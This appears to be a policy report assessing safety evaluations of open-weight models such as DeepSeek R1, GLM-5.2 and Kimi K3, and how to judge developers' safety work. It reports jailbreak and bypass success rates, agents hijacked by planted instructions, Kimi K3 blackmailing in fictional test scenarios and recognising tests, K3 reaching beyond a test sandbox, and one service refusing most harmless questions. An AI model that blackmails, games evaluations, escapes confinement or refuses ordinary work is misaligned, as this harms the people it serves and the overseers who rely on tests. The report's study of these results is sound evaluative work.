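In September 2025, CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow planted instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

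These gaps are too large to blame on small differences in set-up.

CAISI doesn't always test safeguards. Its December 2025 report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covers the model's capabilities and its censorship of political topics, and its 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only capability and cost. A supplier can therefore truthfully say that CAISI evaluated its model even if the evaluation produced no safety results.

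Independent researchers filled part of the gap for Moonshot's next model. In *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, published in April 2026, Yong, Mahajan and colleagues tested the model for misconduct, political bias, and help with weapons and hacking. They found that K2.5 had about as much knowledge useful for making weapons as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused far fewer requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons. Other developers, such as Thinking Machines, have drawn on K2.5, so its weaknesses can matter to them too.

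### GLM-5.2 as a worked example

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 more broadly in July 2026, and the results were mixed.

| Test | How CAISI ran it | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious hacking requests | 30 single requests, alone and with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them both ways |
| Building an exploit as an agent | 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
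| Sensitive biology questions | A private set, graded for compliance and detail but not accuracy | Answered more than American models, fewer than other Chinese ones |
| Hijacking with public attacks | The best of 31 attacks, planted in emails, calendar events and documents | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with attacks tailored to the model | Automated search for new attacks, repeated five times | Held out longer than other open-weight models, less long than closed American ones |

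The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. A tester who counted only how often the model complied would have overstated how much the jailbreaks helped an attacker.

Ten exploit tasks are a small sample. By the earlier arithmetic for flights without a crash, GLM-5.2 might still refuse up to about a quarter of similar tasks, but it very probably doesn't refuse most of them. All ten tasks also involved the same software, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, so the result may not hold for other kinds of attack.

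A second group, the non-profit SaferAI, got a worse result. GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. The two groups' findings are compatible if GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when a prompt states malicious intent, which SaferAI's tasks may not have done.

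GLM-5.2's refusals look like what a student model might learn from a teacher model's chats. A student trained on chats in which the teacher refuses openly malicious questions can learn which wording calls for a refusal. Those chats will include few examples of the teacher stopping halfway through an exploit, partly because a separate filter may end such a session before the teacher gives an answer the student could learn from.

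Other explanations fit this pattern just as well. Z.ai may have developed its own refusal training but relied on chats, as Anthropic did with Claude 4. Z.ai may also have wanted its model to build exploits, since security staff have legitimate reasons to do so and every flaw in the benchmark already has a patch. Commercial incentives could also produce it, because customers will pay for an agent that resists hijacking but have little reason to pay for one that refuses biology questions.

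The test conditions also favoured the American models. When CAISI tested safeguards, it ran the American models with their developers' filters on, as the public uses them, but ran GLM-5.2 without any filter, as someone running the weights would. Some of the American models' advantage in biology may therefore come from filters, which a follower could not have copied by training on those models' answers.

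An assessor could narrow the explanations by giving GLM-5.2 the same exploit task twice, once with written permission from the software's owner and once with a stated criminal purpose. If the model refuses only the second, it is responding to stated intent, and the assessor can ask Z.ai whether it designed the model to do so. Shared mistakes would be better evidence of copying than shared good behaviour. Any careful developer's model will refuse to write ransomware, but if GLM-5.2 refused the same unusual but harmless questions as Claude, coincidence would be a less likely explanation.

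Even proof of copying would not show what Z.ai's engineers understood. The company reported no results of its own for safeguards or hijacking, and CAISI's tests can't show whether Z.ai never ran such tests or kept the results private.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot released its weights. They used two hacking tests. ExploitBench, which also supplied the ten tasks above, scores how far a model gets towards a working exploit for each of 41 known flaws. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The exact ExploitBench scores below come from The Decoder.

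| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Tasks in which the model could run any code it chose on the target | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench earlier that month, so a difference of two or three points on this test probably means little. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

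Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes ran only selected hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so their assessment does not cover biology, hijacking or misconduct.

In the newest test, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With one simple bypass, the rate rose to as much as 99.4%. Moonshot had evidently taught the model to refuse, but testing only direct requests would not have shown how easily its safeguards could be bypassed.

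### Whether Kimi K3 inherited a teacher's caution

Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on general benchmarks but did much worse at building exploits. The Decoder suggests this is because Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, and Anthropic's filters had kept advanced hacking out of them. If so, K3 inherited some of Anthropic's caution as a lack of skill, which left it unable to write a fully working exploit even though it had never learned to refuse.

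The method the institutes used gives this some support. The institutes switched off the American models' filters to measure full ability, so the 76.2% reflects skills that Moonshot could hardly have collected through a public account.

GLM-5.2 gives mixed support. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling the model from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Graphistry and another company, Semgrep, found it about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, but it did poorly at turning flaws into exploits. A filter could explain this difference, since it might allow flaw-finding, which resembles ordinary code review. But a weaker model would show the same pattern without any filter, because exploits are harder to build than flaws are to find. *Assessing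 GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also reports that GLM-5.2 developed custom exploits, so the skill wasn't wholly missing.

Followers' models also lag in subjects that no filter blocks. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% at translating programs between computer languages and 46% on abstract puzzles, while GPT-5.5 scored 78% and 79%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had been roughly level with the leading American models. K3's exploit scores may simply be another case of a follower's model doing worse on difficult tasks that its developer hadn't prepared it for.

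If filters were the cause, K3 should also know little about dangerous biology, which Anthropic's filters restrict too. But *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), the work of one researcher, found that K3 correctly answered 88.9% of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, compared with 85.0% for GPT-4o. Filters blocked Claude Sonnet 4.6 from answering 757 of the same questions. K3's score weakens the hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because K3 could have learned these facts from textbooks and web pages, whereas building exploits takes practice.

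The missing skill soon appeared. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes GLM-5.3's improvement in coding and agent work entirely to further training of GLM-5.2. K3.1 Pro came out three months after K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says it uses the same base model with much more reinforcement learning. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, says it scored 81% on an exploit test, compared with 33% for K3, even after Moonshot had removed some hacking data.

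K3's base model was therefore capable of much more than K3 could do, but it lacked the right later training. Its teacher's answers may have contained no exploits, or Moonshot may not yet have built the necessary exercises. An originator could test the filter explanation by training two students from the same base model, one on answers collected with its filters on and the other with them off. If only the first student was weak at exploits and both did equally well on other tasks, the explanation would be much more convincing.

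Whatever the cause, a buyer or regulator shouldn't count K3's weakness as a safeguard, because it lasted only until the next release.

### Other developers' models under similar tests

Weak safeguards are common in open-weight models from different countries. For *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Cisco's security researchers attacked eight of these models, including ones from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in the United States and Mistral in France. All eight were vulnerable, and attacks that took several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts.

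Closed models also fail. CAISI helped analyse a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. The Next Web reports that the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company that hosts its own model can at least fix it for every customer once someone finds a flaw.

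Some followers' models do well on safety tests. The testing company Holistic AI rated more than 99% of answers from MiniMax's M2 as safe, the same as for Claude 4.5, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 94% and Moonshot's Kimi K2 81%. Anthropic says MiniMax copied far more of Claude's answers than DeepSeek or Moonshot did, so heavy copying evidently doesn't rule out a good refusal score. It isn't clear how much of that copying came before M2, or whether M2's refusals came from Claude or from MiniMax's own work.

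Rankings also change with the test. *Chinese open weight AI models*, from the security company F5, gives GLM-5.2 a score of 46.58 on the company's index of resistance to jailbreaks and planted instructions, well below Alibaba's Qwen3.5 at 81.13 and MiniMax-M2 at about 80. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 more robust than the other Chinese models it tested. Both results may be right, because the tests used different attacks and CAISI's comparison models included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. A buyer should rely on the test closest to its own use rather than on an overall rank.

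### How the results can mislead

CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek and GLM models and ran them on its own servers (TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports this about the 2025 tests). This is the right method for a bank that plans to run the weights itself, but someone using Z.ai's service may get different results because Z.ai can add filters there.

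Agarwal's audit found large differences between Moonshot's service and a copy of Kimi K3's weights run by another company. The model blackmailed someone in 4% of 100 fictional scenarios on the service and in 22% to 26% on the copy, depending on the grading method. The service also refused 70% of harmless test questions, while the copy refused 4%, which Agarwal attributes to Moonshot's filter. The copy lacked the filter and also ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the audit can't show how much each affected the blackmail rate. One person did the audit, and other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on the exact rates.

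Tests with a model's filters off measure what it can do, while tests with them on measure what the public can get from it. Readers who confuse the two can overestimate public access or underestimate the model's ability. The 76.2% that American models scored on ExploitBench with filters off may lead a reader to think that any subscriber can obtain such exploits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 26.4% on Agarwal's biology questions with filters on, but it got 65.1% of the unblocked ones right.

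Models also increasingly recognise tests of misconduct, and a model that does may behave better than it would in real use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never noticing a test to nearly matching American models within a few months. Recognising a test doesn't always prevent misconduct, though. On the copied weights, Kimi K3 said it was in a test in 91% of the blackmail scenarios and still blackmailed someone in about a quarter of them. In another scenario, where it could let someone die, it recognised the test 98% of the time and never did so.

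Testers can also mistake their own errors for a model's misconduct. The security company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had left a test environment in August 2026. The environment came from AISI, and K3 did not try to break into other companies' websites, unlike the American models in some earlier incidents, according to The Straits Times. Frontier Security's founder blamed missing safeguards in the model. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the environment's configuration was at fault. To settle such a dispute, testers should run an American model in the same environment with the same settings.

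CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American companies to win. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee compare Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment and warn that the models may differ in ways ordinary evaluations don't detect. Tang and Yen's experiments support that possibility, since their student models differed in caution but not on refusal tests. But the same could be true of an American model, and the possibility of an undetected difference isn't evidence against any particular company.

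There are still reasons to take CAISI's numbers seriously. It chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it saw the results, reported that the model was cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven tests, and credited GLM-5.2 with resisting hijacking. Outsiders can't repeat its private tests, so the strongest findings are those that testers in other countries, or with other interests, have also reached, as SaferAI did on exploits and biology. Private testers have interests too, since several sell security products.

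All these results describe a model as its developer released it. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, concludes that people can probably remove the refusals from any open-weight model, whoever made it. CAISI therefore treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. A regulator concerned about determined attackers should plan around what an open-weight model from any country can do once its refusals are removed. Refusal rates are more useful to a company that will run the model unaltered and wants to know what its own staff and customers could get from it.

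## Examine the developer's own safety work and the reasons for its gaps

Tests of a released model show how it behaves, but the developer's own safety work is better evidence of what the developer understands. An assessor should ask about the developer's test results, delayed releases and corrected mistakes, because a consistent year-long record of these is much harder to invent than a safety policy, which a company can quickly reword from a rival's.

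### Questions to ask the developer

A developer that understands a danger should have a threat model, an account of who might use its AI model to cause harm, how, and what they would need. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends starting from the most severe outcomes and stating the assumptions, including what tools and skills an attack takes and how capable the attackers are. The forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

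| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who might misuse this model, and what would it give them that they lack now? | Describes particular attackers, the step that stops them today, and a test of whether the model helps with that step | Lists dangers copied from another company's policy |
| What did you test before release, and on which version? | Gives dates and versions, includes tests with refusals switched off, and shows the bad results | Offers general benchmark scores, or tests of an earlier version |
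| Which test result last changed a decision? | Names the result, the decision and the person who made it | Says every test went well |
| What went wrong most recently, and what did you change? | Explains the cause, the repair, and how staff checked that the repair worked | Reports no incidents, or blocked only the one prompt that a user complained about |
| Why is this threshold here and not higher or lower? | Describes what the model could do on either side of it, and when the company would revise it | Says it is the industry standard |
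| What would make you relax a safeguard? | States the conditions and how the company would check them | Says it would match its competitors |

A well-briefed spokesperson could answer all six questions well, so the assessor should also put them to the engineers who ran the tests and ask for documents written before the release. A small company may have less to show, but someone there should be able to describe a test that went badly.

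### Moonshot's change of course

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without a safety evaluation, and outside researchers published one in April. The change log in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* shows that the company fixed other faults quickly, removing a default instruction that confused users and correcting an error in the chat template on 29 January. In July, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits for CAISI and its British counterpart.

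In October, Moonshot took a different approach with K3.1 Pro, removing hacking-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On Moonshot's in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures.

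The comparison is the best evidence of understanding in Moonshot's record, because a company that only wanted to look careful could have announced the filtering and left out the second number. Together, the two numbers show that the filtering had a modest effect. K3 had scored 33.3% on the same test, so the unfiltered version improved by about 57 points, and the filtering removed fewer than 10 of them. K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than K3. Maier calls Moonshot's account frank and unusual for a product launch.

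Moonshot's reason for the filtering is harder to assess. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Constantin takes the "frontier" to mean the best that freely available models can do, and reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. On that reading, the unfiltered model would have set a new record for open models and the filtered one did not. But the rule depends on what rivals have released, and doesn't set a level of hacking skill that would be too dangerous to release openly.

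An assessor should also ask how long the reduction would last. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so filtering the later training stages could not remove anything K3 had already learned. Someone who downloads the weights might be able to restore the missing skill with a little extra training. If Moonshot's engineers tried this before the release, they can say how much training it took. Otherwise, they know how the filtering affected the released model but not how much it would slow down an attacker.

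Moonshot had other reasons to act. A week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that look for software flaws. The proposal probably didn't prompt the filtering by itself, since Moonshot must have planned the training earlier, but the company may have known such rules were coming. The White House had also accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and K3 had left a test environment in August.

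### DeepSeek's tests and the Chinese commitments

DeepSeek's first paper on R1, in January 2025, contained very little about safety. It did report that safety training made R1 refuse some questions on a test of Chinese factual knowledge. R1 scored about 64% and would otherwise have scored over 70%. DeepSeek didn't say which questions R1 refused.

DeepSeek added much more on safety to its paper during peer review, before Nature published it in September 2025. The company had tested R1 on public and in-house sets of harmful questions, in many languages and with jailbreaks. It rated the model's safety as moderate without a filter, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and considerably higher with the filter used on DeepSeek's own service. It also advised anyone running the weights to add a similar filter. DeepSeek therefore understood that much of its protection would not reach people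 who downloaded the model. CAISI's jailbreak tests of a later version of R1 confirmed this lack of protection the same month.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published tests of dangerous capabilities for V4, which DeepSeek released in 2026. DeepSeek may have run some privately. It had already shown that it could do this work and write it up, so lack of skill is unlikely to be why it published none. A scientific journal can require a safety section before it publishes a paper, but nobody could require one before DeepSeek launched V4.

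In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams and test their models before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai and the French company Mistral had also promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. By June 2026 neither had done so, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had no framework either. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

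These companies had plenty of examples to learn from. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counts thirteen organisations that had published a framework by October 2025, including the Shanghai AI Lab. A company that still has none may lack people who could put one into practice, or may not want to make a promise that outsiders could check.

### What the safety index measures

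The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the areas to get each company's overall score, where 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D.

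Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. The table shows the six lowest-ranked companies. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and the last column gives the institute's account of what each company published about its main model.

| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Published tests for dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | Biology and chemistry, hacking, loss of control |
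| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | Safety evaluations mentioned without details |
| Alibaba | Not graded | 0.87 | None |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | Biology and chemistry, hacking, deception |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | None |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | None |

The three failing companies are American, Chinese and French, so weak safety work is not limited to China. The top three are all American, but Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, drew no firm conclusion from that. He told Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that they might do well because they are American or because they are the richest and have worked on safety longest.

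Like the December 2025 edition, the index depends heavily on company disclosures that it acknowledges it cannot verify. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that four of the nine companies (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) didn't answer the survey meant to fill the gaps. One indicator gives credit for answering that survey, and another for endorsing a call, organised by the institute itself, to prohibit superintelligence. A company could do neither and still understand its own model very well.

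The index also has no grade for Moonshot and is out of date in places. It assessed xAI on Grok 4.1 and Meta on Muse Spark, but both companies had newer models by July, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The index is still useful if an assessor skips the overall grade and reads the evidence on risk assessment, which includes what each company tested and on which version.

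A higher grade in the index doesn't guarantee stronger safeguards. FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each failed for under $300, even though Google DeepMind had a C in the index and xAI an F. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held.

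### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI both hired from originators. xAI's founding team in 2023 included researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Meta recruited heavily from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025. If safety understanding simply moved with staff, both companies' safety work should have improved.

Meta has improved somewhat. Before releasing Muse Spark, it tested a version without refusals and could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack. It classed the unprotected model as high risk, added safeguards, and released the model after judging the remaining risk to be moderate or lower. Meta answers the question about decisions fairly well, because it identified a result that required extra protection. Its answer on thresholds is weaker, since the institute's reviewers found that it had not disclosed its thresholds. The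 reviewers also criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from speaking against the company.

xAI tested Grok 4.1 for knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking, and for deception and manipulation. The model did worse than its predecessor on both deception and manipulation, and xAI released it anyway. The company may have had a good reason, but its published account assigns the model no level of risk, and the reviewers found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. They also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

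The reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms, citing reports that Grok had generated sexual images of children on a large scale and that people had used it to digitally undress others in photographs, including minors. A developer doesn't need experience at an originator to foresee that people will ask an image generator for such images.

The two records suggest that hiring from originators helps only if the company gives the recruits safety work and acts on what they find. Both companies are subject to California's law on frontier AI, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so the law doesn't explain the difference between them. xAI's recruits may have worked mainly on capability, in which case the company hired people with the wrong kind of experience. An assessor can test both explanations by asking what each recruit did at the previous company and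 which decisions they can now block.

FAR.AI's results point more towards priorities as the reason for xAI's gaps. Alongside its rankings, the group proposed a minimum standard for safeguards consisting entirely of defences that other developers already use, so xAI did not have to invent anything to meet it. The company may have lacked the know-how to build those defences well, but it had the money to hire people who had it.

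### Inability and unwillingness

A developer is unable to build a safeguard if its staff couldn't build it even with enough time and money. It is unwilling if they could build it but the company would rather spend the money elsewhere or avoid annoying its customers. Most followers are probably unable in some cases and unwilling in others, since they may be able to prevent one kind of harm but not another.

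DeepSeek's use of Claude suggests that the gaps in its safety work are a matter of choice. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects. If so, DeepSeek had identified a kind of answer it didn't want, found a stronger model to write better ones, and planned to train on them. The same method could produce careful answers to questions about dangerous chemicals. However, Anthropic inferred the purpose from the requests and did not say how many of the 150,000 exchanges were like this.

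The method might also work less well for chemicals, since the student models that Zhang and colleagues trained on a strong teacher's answers to harmful questions often became less safe. A developer that had used it successfully for politics could therefore make the problem worse while trying to fix it.

Moonshot's change of course fits either explanation. In about nine months, it went from publishing no safety evaluation to running a controlled experiment on its own training data. That speed suggests that it already had the skill and began to use it when the pressure increased, but nine months is also long enough for good engineers to learn. Filtering data is one of the simpler precautions, since engineers can remove hacking exercises without deciding which users deserve help.

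The clearest sign that a developer was unable to close a safety gap is training that misses the hard cases. A simple bypass defeats K3.1 Pro's refusals, and GLM-5.2's refusals don't extend to building an exploit step by step. A company that didn't care would have had little reason to train these refusals, except perhaps to look good on simple tests. An assessor should therefore ask whether the staff knew about the hard cases before outsiders published them.

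### Whether censorship is an easier task

Censoring politics is easier than stopping a model from helping with weapons. A developer can block a political subject for every user, but a question about a software flaw may come from a criminal or from the person whose job is to repair it. This difference weakens the argument, common among critics of Chinese developers, that a company able to censor politics could also prevent help with weapons.

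The reply is partly right. Chinese developers also have an official test for forbidden content. Under the standard that regulators use, a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions in a set it ought not to answer, and at most 5% of those in a set it ought to answer. A developer can keep adjusting its model until the model passes. Nobody has given developers a comparable test for requests that could be either harmless or dangerous, and experts would disagree about how a model should respond to many of them.

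But some weapons questions are as easy to recognise as political ones. A company can recognise a request for instructions to make a named nerve agent without any subtle judgement about the user. Censorship has hard cases too, because people refer to forbidden events through puns, dates and historical comparisons. A company that keeps up with these has staff who can collect examples, train a filter and update it when users find a way round it. Those skills would also help prevent misuse.

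CAISI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking also suggests that effort depends on who is checking. It found that the model censored political subjects heavily in Chinese but much less in English. Moonshot's engineers could have extended the censorship to English, so the gap probably reflects what Chinese regulators pay attention to.

An assessor can make the comparison fairer by testing both subjects at the same difficulty. The assessor would ask the model directly about a banned political event and about making a nerve agent, then repeat both questions with the same public jailbreak. If the model still refuses the political question but answers the weapons one, the developer probably knew how to resist that jailbreak and applied the knowledge only to politics. If the model answers both, the developer's methods may be too weak for either subject. The assessor should run the test in Chinese and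 English, on the company's own service and on the downloaded weights.

### What companies gain from safety work

China's binding rules on AI services require security assessments, labels on generated content and refusals of some requests. A Chinese developer that breaks them can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, and can lose its licence. According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the most severe risks, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over a model. The government recommends testing for these risks in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, but the law doesn't require companies to do it.

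Chinese companies publish few voluntary promises, perhaps partly because they expect the government to set the requirements. The index's reviewers accepted that the legal setting matters, but still called leaving the most severe risks entirely to the government "complete passivity". American companies also do the safety work that somebody checks. For example, xAI published a safety framework, but the framework's thresholds seem to have little influence on what the company releases.

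Incentives can also favour safety. Z.ai answered the institute's survey and received credit for its incident-response arrangements. The reviewers also credited Alibaba with properly addressing a case in which one of its agents acted without permission. A company that wants foreign customers for its agents has good reason to handle such incidents well, because those customers will give the agents access to their own systems.

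### When a rival's release becomes a reason to relax

Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make safeguards depend on what competitors do, though some do so only implicitly. Under OpenAI's framework, if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must first confirm that the rival has done this, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and announce the change. It must also still protect its model better than the rival does.

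Anthropic's policy at the time allowed something similar, because the company reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Meta's rule was less direct, placing a model at the highest level of risk only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". That is hard to say of any model once a rival has released a similar one.

Companies have since weakened their safety pledges. Sabina Nong, who led the index's research, told Krishan that Anthropic once promised to pause on its own if it crossed certain safety thresholds, but now promises only to consider a pause if its competitors do the same. OpenAI attached similar conditions, while Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their pledges.

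The reasoning behind these clauses makes sense for some risks. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a particular poison, a second company protects few people by having its own model refuse. But Williams and colleagues point out that a company can easily misjudge a rival's model or its safeguards. Attackers may not know about the rival's model, may find it harder to use, or may do more damage by combining both models.

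The clauses make even less sense for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a follower's model gives dangerous medical advice 50 times per million conversations and has 1 million conversations a day. An originator's model gives such advice 5 times per million and has 20 million conversations a day. Together they produce 150 dangerous answers a day. If the originator relaxes its safeguards to the follower's level, the total rises to 1,050, even though the originator's model is no worse than the follower's. Williams and colleagues note that no aviation company could expect a regulator to accept lower safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

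A follower that doesn't understand its own safeguards can therefore weaken those of a company that does. Followers can use the same argument in return, and Moonshot's aim for K3.1 Pro comes close to it. If every developer of open-weight models strictly followed that aim, the hacking ability of open models would stop rising. But one developer that ignored it would raise the limit for the others. An assessor who finds a competitor clause should ask which rival models the company has compared its own with, who made the comparison, and whether the company has ever used the clause.

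### How to tell the explanations apart

An assessor with some influence over the developer can learn more about the reason for a gap by offering an incentive or technical help separately. A large buyer could offer a contract on condition that the model passes a specified jailbreak test within two months, without providing any technical help. A developer that passes quickly, and also does well on similar jailbreaks that the buyer kept private, probably had the ability already. A government institute could instead give the developer a working repair and a test for it, with no reward attached. If the next release includes the repair, lack of knowledge was probably the main obstacle. If the developer acknowledges the help but changes nothing, more teaching is unlikely to help.

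| Explanation | What the assessor would expect to see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer doesn't know how | Real effort that misses hard cases, staff surprised by outside results, improvement once someone explains the problem | Teaching, shared tests and experienced staff |
| The developer knows how but gains too little from it | Good work where a regulator or customer checks and little elsewhere, rapid improvement when a contract or law requires it | Legal duties, liability and contract terms |
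| The developer would act if its rivals did | Safeguards that depend on competitors' releases, support for rules that bind everyone | A common minimum standard that outsiders enforce |

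## Pass on the safety knowledge that is missing

A developer that is willing to close a safety gap but doesn't know how needs help from someone who has already done it. The best teacher is often a competitor, sometimes in a rival country. Nuclear powers have faced the same difficulty, because a warhead that explodes by accident or in the wrong hands can endanger countries that didn't build it.

### Locks for other countries' warheads

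In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined four cases in which the United States could have helped another nuclear power secure its warheads. He looked at two kinds of device. A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from arming a warhead without the right code. An environmental sensing device prevents arming until it detects the conditions of a real attack, such as the acceleration of a missile launch, so the warhead should stay unarmed if it falls from a lorry.

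The first locks were simple enough to explain in a sentence. Later ones are complex because engineers build them deep into the warhead, where a thief can't easily get past them.

The cases and decisions in the table come from Ding. The ratings of political cost and proliferation risk (the risk of spreading nuclear weapons) are rough judgements.

| Recipient | Device | Contact between weapons engineers | Political cost | Proliferation risk | US decision |
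|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Basic | Little | High | Low | Shared |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Limited | High | Low | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Very little | High | High | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Regular | Lower | Low | Shared |

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, so Soviet engineers could understand the idea without meeting an American.

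Advising on complex devices takes far more conversation. An American engineer has to ask how the other country's warhead works, and may reveal how the American one does. Ding argues that this is practical only when the two sides' engineers meet regularly, because they can then pass on tacit knowledge and learn which subjects to avoid. American and Russian laboratory directors began visiting each other's weapons laboratories in February 1992, and their governments agreed on warhead safety exchanges in December 1994. Pakistan had no such relationship with the United States, and its officials worried that American locks might hide a switch for disabling their weapons.

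A simpler explanation is that governments help when doing so is politically easy and won't spread nuclear weapons. This explains the Pakistani and Russian cases as well as Ding's theory does. But political difficulty alone predicts the wrong outcome in the Soviet case, and proliferation risk alone predicts the wrong outcome in China's, since China had been a nuclear power since 1964. A defender of the simpler view could reply that a speech is politically much easier than a programme of technical aid, and that after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 no American president could easily have offered China such aid. Accusations of Chinese spying at American weapons laboratories ended the discussions in 1999.

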